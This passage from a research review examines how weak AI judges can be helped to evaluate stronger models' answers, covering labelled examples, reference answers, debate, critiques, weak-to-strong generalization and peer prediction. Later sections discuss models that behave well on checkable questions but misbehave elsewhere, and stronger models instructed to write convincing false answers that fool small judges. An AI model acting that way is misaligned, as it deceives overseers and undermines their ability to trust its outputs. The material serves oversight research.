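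How much the reference helped also depended on the instructions. With a prompt that gave little guidance on using the reference, Shi and colleagues found an average accuracy of 74.0% when the reference was GPT-4o's answer and 73.3% when it was the judge's own. RefEval tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down material that goes beyond it. Another prompt, which only had the judge pick the response more similar to the reference, reached 77.7%. Much of the gain may therefore come from replacing a hard judgment with an easier comparison.

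These judges compared responses and needed no acceptance threshold. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that marked each answer correct or incorrect. Six models wrote 1,200 answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and finance, and human analysts graded the answers. Five of the models judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table gives kappa for four of the judges, separately for the questions each judge had answered correctly and incorrectly.

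| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | incorrect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
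| Qwen-2.5-7B | incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B couldn't answer, its verdicts were barely better than chance without a reference. Using its own answer as the reference helped a little, and using a human-written answer helped a great deal. Giving a judge its own answer mostly makes its verdicts depend more on its ability to solve the problem. In *Do Before You Judge*, doing so raised the correlation between solving and judging by 0.35 on average.

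Reference answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written ones, provided that people had first confirmed they were correct.

### When the reference is wrong, incomplete or ignored

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. One question is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error and got 0 instead of 3, so a judge that relies on this reference will reject the right answer.

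The researchers then deliberately gave judges wrong references, and the judges rejected many correct answers. References taken from other questions didn't have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can do more harm than an unrelated one. However, a wrong reference affects only the verdicts on one question's answers, while a mislabelled example in a fixed prompt can affect every verdict.

A wrong reference can also make a judge accept a wrong target answer, if the stronger model gave the same wrong answer. Suppose the stronger model also fails 30% of the questions where the target answer is wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. A judge that only compares final answers would then accept 18% of the wrong target answers. The 60% is roughly the rate that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on one set of exam questions.

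Even a correct reference can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that reference-based judges wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left something out. Answers that don't match such a reference should therefore be checked again, although a match is good evidence that an answer is right.

Some judges ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced true references with false ones and told 13 judges to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference. On science questions, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy at this fell from 95.0% to 45.7% when the false references were random terms of the same type. With plausible false references, it fell from 91.0% to 74.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the random terms. Adding examples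 to the prompt didn't solve the problem, nor did step-by-step reasoning or more detailed instructions.

Rejecting a false reference is sensible if the goal is to find the truth, but a judge with a firm false belief might also reject a true one. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, true references helped most on questions the judges had got wrong, which suggests that this isn't the usual outcome.

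### Having a stronger model criticise the answer

A stronger model can also point out a specific flaw for the judge to check, such as the missing discounts in the ticket answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such criticism on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. A copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree and gave its reasons, and both could then reply. A weaker judge read the exchange and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge read only the answer and its author's defence. The judges had no reference answers or labelled examples.

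The outcome measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Stronger model → judge | Problems each could solve | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 74% → 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
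| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 63% → 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 61% → 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 68% → 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65% → 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B shrank to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy.

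Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers and rejected about the same share of the correct ones. This suggests that the judge became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than stricter overall. In consultancy, the author's defence made judges more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. On the programming problems, adding a second independent defender didn't match the gain from debate, so the longer transcript alone doesn't explain it.

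In the three successful pairings, the critic classified answers better than a judge that saw only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

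*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the successful case, the task was to write a program that builds a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected requests only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so three nodes can't give a total of 3. The judge had accepted the program without the critic, but rejected the program after working through this case.

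In the failure, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program did not have, and dismissed the objection.

In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening argument reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate, so the replies added almost nothing. A single critique can therefore replace the full debate and takes much less computation.

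The results are less encouraging for small judges. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, didn't benefit, and the judges that did scored within about 3 points of the critic. A developer who cared only about accuracy could use the critic's verdict without a judge. A separate judge makes more sense when the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues didn't instruct any critic to mislead.

### Costs and missing comparisons

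A practical advantage of labelled examples over references and critiques is that the stronger model runs only in advance. Corrected scores and reweighting share this advantage, and the labelled answers they use don't have to come from a stronger model.

| Method | Stronger model's work | Ground truth needed | Judge's extra work | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | a few answers, once | a mark for each example | a longer prompt for every target | the threshold moves the wrong way, or a mark is wrong |
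| Corrected scores | none, or some answers once | preferably 100 or more marks | none | the judge still can't tell which answers are better |
| Reweighted attributes | none, or some answers once | roughly 32 to 256 labels per type of question | 12 to 174 calls per pair | the judge's observations are wrong |
| Reference answer | one answer per question | none, but checking the answers helps | a slightly longer prompt | the reference is wrong or incomplete, or the judge ignores it |
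| Critique | one critique per target answer | none, except for a trial run | reading and checking the objection | the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge doesn't check |

Reference answers can be cheap when the judge evaluates many answers to the same question. Shi and colleagues paid about 40 US dollars for 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, and their small judges used each one for ten comparisons. If each question has only one answer to judge, the stronger model could judge it directly for a similar price. A stronger model can also write background notes on a whole topic, which can be reused for many questions.

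Nobody appears to have compared all these methods with the same judge and target answers. It is therefore unknown whether eight labelled examples help a small judge more than one reference answer, or whether 100 labels are more useful in a prompt or in a correction formula. A fair comparison would also include averaged scores and a one-sentence criterion, which need no labels and worked better than graded answers in Lail and Markham's tests.

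A developer can combine some of the methods, for instance by putting eight labelled answers in the prompt and using the others to set the threshold. The two groups have to stay separate because the judge will score an answer more accurately if the prompt includes that answer's mark, and a threshold based on such scores would be wrong for new answers.

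## Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight: who can label the examples

Grade-school arithmetic problems have known answers, but overseers most need help with questions that nobody can yet check. Two lines of safety research address such questions. Scalable oversight makes the overseer stronger, for instance by giving it an AI assistant, whereas weak-to-strong generalization relies on the stronger model to learn the right task from a weak overseer's faulty labels.

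Showing a weak judge a stronger model's labelled answers is closer to scalable oversight than to weak-to-strong generalization, because the help goes to the overseer. This is difficult because the judge needs labels better than the ones it could produce itself.

### Weak labels for a strong model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for people who supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

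PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If the large model scores 70% after learning from the small one's labels, the PGR is 50%.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap (a PGR of about 50%) when its supervisor was a model of roughly GPT-2's level. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. On the third task, a judging task in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 10%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

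Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with five weakly labelled examples on seven of the language tasks. Several of these tasks ask whether a given answer is correct, so the prompts resemble the arithmetic prompt, except that here the weak model supplies the marks and the strong model is the judge. The largest models did at least as well with these prompts as with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, but small models did poorly. True labels worked better than weak ones. The researchers suspect that their set-up makes prompting look more effective than it is, because the models had probably seen similar questions in their training text.

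Later work mostly identifies limits to weak-to-strong generalization. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on true ones, and that confidently wrong labels can derail learning when the new questions differ from the training questions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression and finds that a student can filter out a teacher's random errors, but that the teacher's blind spots limit what the student can learn.

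These results give little reason to expect a small judge to overcome errors in the labels it is shown. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists existing explanations for why a student beats its teacher: the student has more capacity, stronger regularization keeps it from fitting every label, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. A small judge has less capacity than the model whose answers it reads, and putting examples in its prompt involves no training.

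### Help in both directions

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a strong model (Qwen-7B) help a weak judge (Qwen-1.8B-chat), then used the judge's labels to teach the strong model. They used science exam questions from the SciQ dataset. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

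The strong model first wrote a short note with background knowledge about the question. The weak model read the note and then judged whether the answer was correct. Its accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, with gains in four of five subjects, especially chemistry. Combining the verdicts of 11 such runs raised accuracy to 76.8%. This is direct evidence that a stronger model's text can help a weaker judge, though the notes contained no labelled answers. Because the strong model wrote each note for a specific question, a note could contain the correct answer, much as a reference answer does.

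Debate between two copies of the strong model, one arguing for each answer and one against, didn't help the weak model. Its accuracy was 64.2% after one round, 66.2% after two and 66.7% after three, compared with 67.6% alone. In one case, the weak model on its own rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to what organic chemistry studies, but accepted it after reading both arguments. Sang and colleagues suspect that the long, contradictory context was too much for a model of this size, and that the strong model, which had no instruction tuning, was a poor debater. Debate between newer models did help some weak judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

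The researchers then used the weak model's labels to teach the strong model, either by fine-tuning or by putting five labelled answers in its prompt.

| Help for the weak model | Accuracy of its labels | Strong model, fine-tuned | Strong model, prompted | Prompted, with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% | | |
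| Background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| Notes, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% | | |

Labels that were 7.3 points more accurate improved the prompted model by only 0.2 points, or about four answers if the test set had 2,000. One reason is that five examples leave little room for improvement. On average, 1.6 of the five labels are wrong at 67.6% accuracy and 1.3 are wrong at 74.9%. The strong model was also much better at the task than its labeller. The paper gives no zero-shot score for the strong model, so the labelled examples may have contributed very little in either case.

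Adding the weak model's confidence to each label seemed to help more, by about 2 points. But that prompt also included a warning that some examples might contain errors, which alone could explain part of the gain. Choosing examples similar to the target question raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.7%, also a larger gain than the better labels produced.

In separate experiments with GPT-2 models, Sang and colleagues combined many weak labellers. A group of 17 small models reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a single model. Two of the three larger students improved as a result, but the largest didn't. Training each new labeller to focus on its predecessors' mistakes raised label accuracy by at most one percentage point and didn't consistently help the students.

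### Where the marks can come from

An answer key is the easiest source of labels, but it covers only questions that someone has already solved. For hard questions, the key depends on experts, who can be wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite earlier work in which people who had or were studying for physics doctorates got up to 40% of some specialised problems wrong.

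Unlike an answer key, tests can check a program that nobody has written before, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. For example, the faulty tree-building program from Elasky and colleagues' experiments could pass a set of tests that didn't include an impossible request, and the prompt would then present the program to the judge as "correct".

Experts can check the reasoning itself. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, an invented language, and had experts confirm them or identify the errors. The experts also checked the questions, and approved only 222 of 319 adversarially chosen medical items and 120 of 192 Lojban items as unambiguous and ready to use. Such work is slow and expensive for a large dataset, but a prompt with eight examples needs very little of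 it.

The harder limit is people's ability to judge the examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task at which language models are far better than humans. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in a prompt, and only 53.8% of their labels were right, so a judge given those examples would see almost as many wrong labels as right ones.

A stronger model could label the examples itself, but it would label any mistake it missed as correct. If it is also the model being assessed, the judge would be using that model's own labels as the standard for its answers. An older, more trusted model would avoid this conflict of interest, but it would probably be less capable than the model being assessed.

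Another approach needs no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* searches for a set of logically consistent labels that a model can predict from one another. This works only if the model already has the relevant concept. When the researchers tested the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, asking only which of two poems was better, it did no better than guessing. It would presumably also miss an answer key's unusual rule, such as treating a missing unit as an error.

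Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods under less favourable conditions. In some experiments, Llama 3.1 8B judged model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, a task close to the arithmetic prompt. One method had the judge label some solutions, label the solutions again with those labels in its prompt, and repeat.

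Three changes made the task harder. The first added irrelevant features to some solutions, such as extra exclamation marks or a character who agrees with the answer. The second varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. The third, tested with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, mixed the solutions with political opinions that have no right answer. None of the methods was reliable under any of these conditions, and combining methods only partly made up for the losses. A judge could therefore label its own examples by some feature other than correctness, and the next round of examples would reinforce the mistake.

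### From easy questions to hard ones

A natural reply is that the examples don't have to be as hard as the targets. A developer could take labelled answers to easy questions, where the marks are trustworthy, and hope that the judge applies the same standard to hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this idea on models that answered questions themselves, so their evidence about judges is indirect. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

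SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) ÷ (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard questions, measured after easy examples, after hard examples, and without examples. If a model scores 40% without examples, 48% with easy ones and 50% with hard ones, the SGR is 80%. A high SGR doesn't mean high accuracy, since this model still gets about half of the hard questions wrong.

On school science, university-level exams, general knowledge and GSM8K, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. This held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, both when they were trained on the examples and when they were given eight or ten in a prompt. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones had more wrong labels or were too expensive to collect in equal numbers. The benefit sometimes began to fall when the difference in difficulty was large.

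Hase and colleagues think easy examples bring out knowledge and skills a model already has, however hard the question is. If so, the method suits a judge that can already follow hard solutions but applies the wrong standard to them.

Burns and colleagues' chess experiments were less encouraging. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, and often on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models without this training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, where every label was correct, including harder training examples generally raised accuracy, but small models' accuracy began to fall once the examples became too hard for them. This drop is one more reason to give a small judge examples it can understand.

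Judging may also transfer less well than answering from easy questions to hard ones. A strong generator might get 95% of easy questions right but only 50% of hard ones, so a judge that takes its acceptance threshold from the easy examples would be too lenient on the hard targets. The hard answers may also contain different kinds of mistakes.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) divides competition mathematics problems into three easier and two harder levels, and tests separately how well models that write solutions and models that evaluate them generalize from the easier levels to the harder ones. A prompting experiment could use the same division, with labelled solutions from the easier levels in one prompt, labelled solutions from the harder levels in another, and the same hard targets for both.

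Questions with reliable marks can also be hard. Some olympiad problems with known answers are harder than many practical questions that nobody can check. A developer could therefore choose examples that are as hard as the uncheckable questions but on a different subject. It is an open question whether a small judge would handle a difference in subject better than a difference in difficulty.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

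Correct answers reached by bad reasoning are a bigger problem in oversight than in arithmetic, where the final number is usually what matters. Someone assessing a proof or a research plan may have only the reasoning to check, and examples labelled only by whether the final answer is correct can teach a judge to overlook that reasoning.

The judge's own verdict can also be right by luck. Recchia and colleagues therefore scored both whether a model classified a solution correctly and whether it found the same error as the expert. Their coding data includes arguments in which the verdict on a program is correct but the error is misidentified. A judge that rejects the ticket answer because of its layout would classify it correctly without finding the actual error.

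For a judge with labelled examples, the second score would help show whether the judge had learned to check solutions or to use a shortcut that works on familiar questions. The experts' notes could also go into the prompt, so that the ticket example would read "incorrect: the discount applies to all three tickets".

### Generators that behave well when someone can check

So far the generator has made honest mistakes, but a more capable model might also behave differently when it recognises that a question has a known answer. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes a related problem in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model behaves as intended in cases its weak supervisor knows about but misbehaves in cases the supervisor doesn't know.

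Labelled examples would be poor protection against a model that is honest on checkable questions and dishonest on others. All the examples come from checkable questions, so they would show only the model's good behaviour, and a high share of "correct" marks could make the judge more lenient on the questions where the model is dishonest. One possible remedy is to include convincing false answers that a model was instructed to write for questions with known answers.

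In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) came close to testing this remedy. Judges with 135 million to 7 billion parameters scored answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The answers came from models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, some instructed to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. Without examples, the judges did worse than random guessing at identifying the honest answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

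The researchers then gave the judges examples of honest, deceptive and mistaken answers, scored by GPT-4o. The Qwen judges saw six examples and the smaller SmolLM judges saw three. The judges again did worse than the researchers' own method when the size difference was large. This is nearly direct evidence because the weak judges read a stronger model's grades, although those grades didn't come from an answer key.

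The six examples covered only two questions, one about criminal law and one about spiders, while the test covered 85 subjects. A larger and more varied set might do better. But a judge that doesn't know enough chemistry to tell whether a chemistry answer is true won't learn it from an example in which a false answer about spiders is scored 1.

Qiu and colleagues' own method, peer prediction, needs no marks. Several models answer the same question. A small model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second answer earns a high score if it makes the first easier to predict:

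score of answer s = Σₜ [log P(answer t | answer s) − log P(answer t)]

The sum runs over the other models' answers. Suppose the expert gives one model's answer a probability of 0.2. An honest answer that raises this probability to 0.6 scores log 3, or about 1.1, while a deceptive answer that lowers it to 0.05 scores about −1.4. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff when all the models share the same priors, and that a large and varied group can make up for differences in those priors.

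Unlike ordinary judging, peer prediction became better at exposing deception as the size gap between the expert and the other models grew, even when those models were over 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a small expert can't solve the problem itself, so it depends more on the answers it reads, and a false one does more damage to its predictions. In a training experiment, rewards based on a 135-million-parameter expert restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through training on deceptive answers.

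The method is less impressive at predicting whether an answer is correct. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the judge or expert | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

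The 7-billion-parameter judge did best, and peer prediction with an expert of that size did worse than chance. The choice of expert also matters for exposing deception. A 1.5-billion-parameter expert scored an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B above a deceptive copy on 77% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a few questions with known answers, so even peer prediction benefits from some true labels.

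Agreement among the other models can also mislead the expert. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four other models were deceptive. A smaller expert was less easily misled. Honest models that make the same mistake could cause a similar problem, because one model's wrong answer helps predict the same wrong answer from another. Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes.

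### Weak models as critics

A weak model that can't reliably judge a strong model's answers might still be able to criticise them usefully. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the weak model as a critic and leaving the solving to the strong model. A critic can point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking without knowing the right answer. In the experiments, the strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

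The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), IFEval (following precise instructions) and 60 competition mathematics problems from AIME. On the first two, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) critiqued Phi-4 (14 billion). On AIME, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B. In the last three columns, a question counts as solved if any of 16 final answers is correct.

| Test | One answer, no critique | One answer, critique | 16 answers, no critique | 16 answers, critique | 16 answers, harmful critique |
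|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | |

With one answer, the gains on GPQA Diamond and AIME are only two or three questions. The larger gains with 16 answers are less useful to an overseer, who would need to know which of the 16 is right.

The researchers also didn't test what happens when the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so the second attempt may account for some of the improvement. For the last column, they chose critiques that had turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, where such critiques existed. On IFEval, the strong model still did 10 points better with these than without revision, so the second attempt seems likely to have helped there. On GPQA Diamond, harmful critiques removed the whole gain, so the content of the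 critique mattered.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a good critique. On IFEval, its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end. For training, they kept only critiques that led to a correct revised answer. This selection again requires known answers, although the critic itself does not.

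A critic also doesn't replace a judge. To critique the ticket answer, the weak model would only need to ask whether every student got the discount. The stronger model could then redo the sum, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept the new total. A dishonest model could also revise its answer without correcting the flaw.
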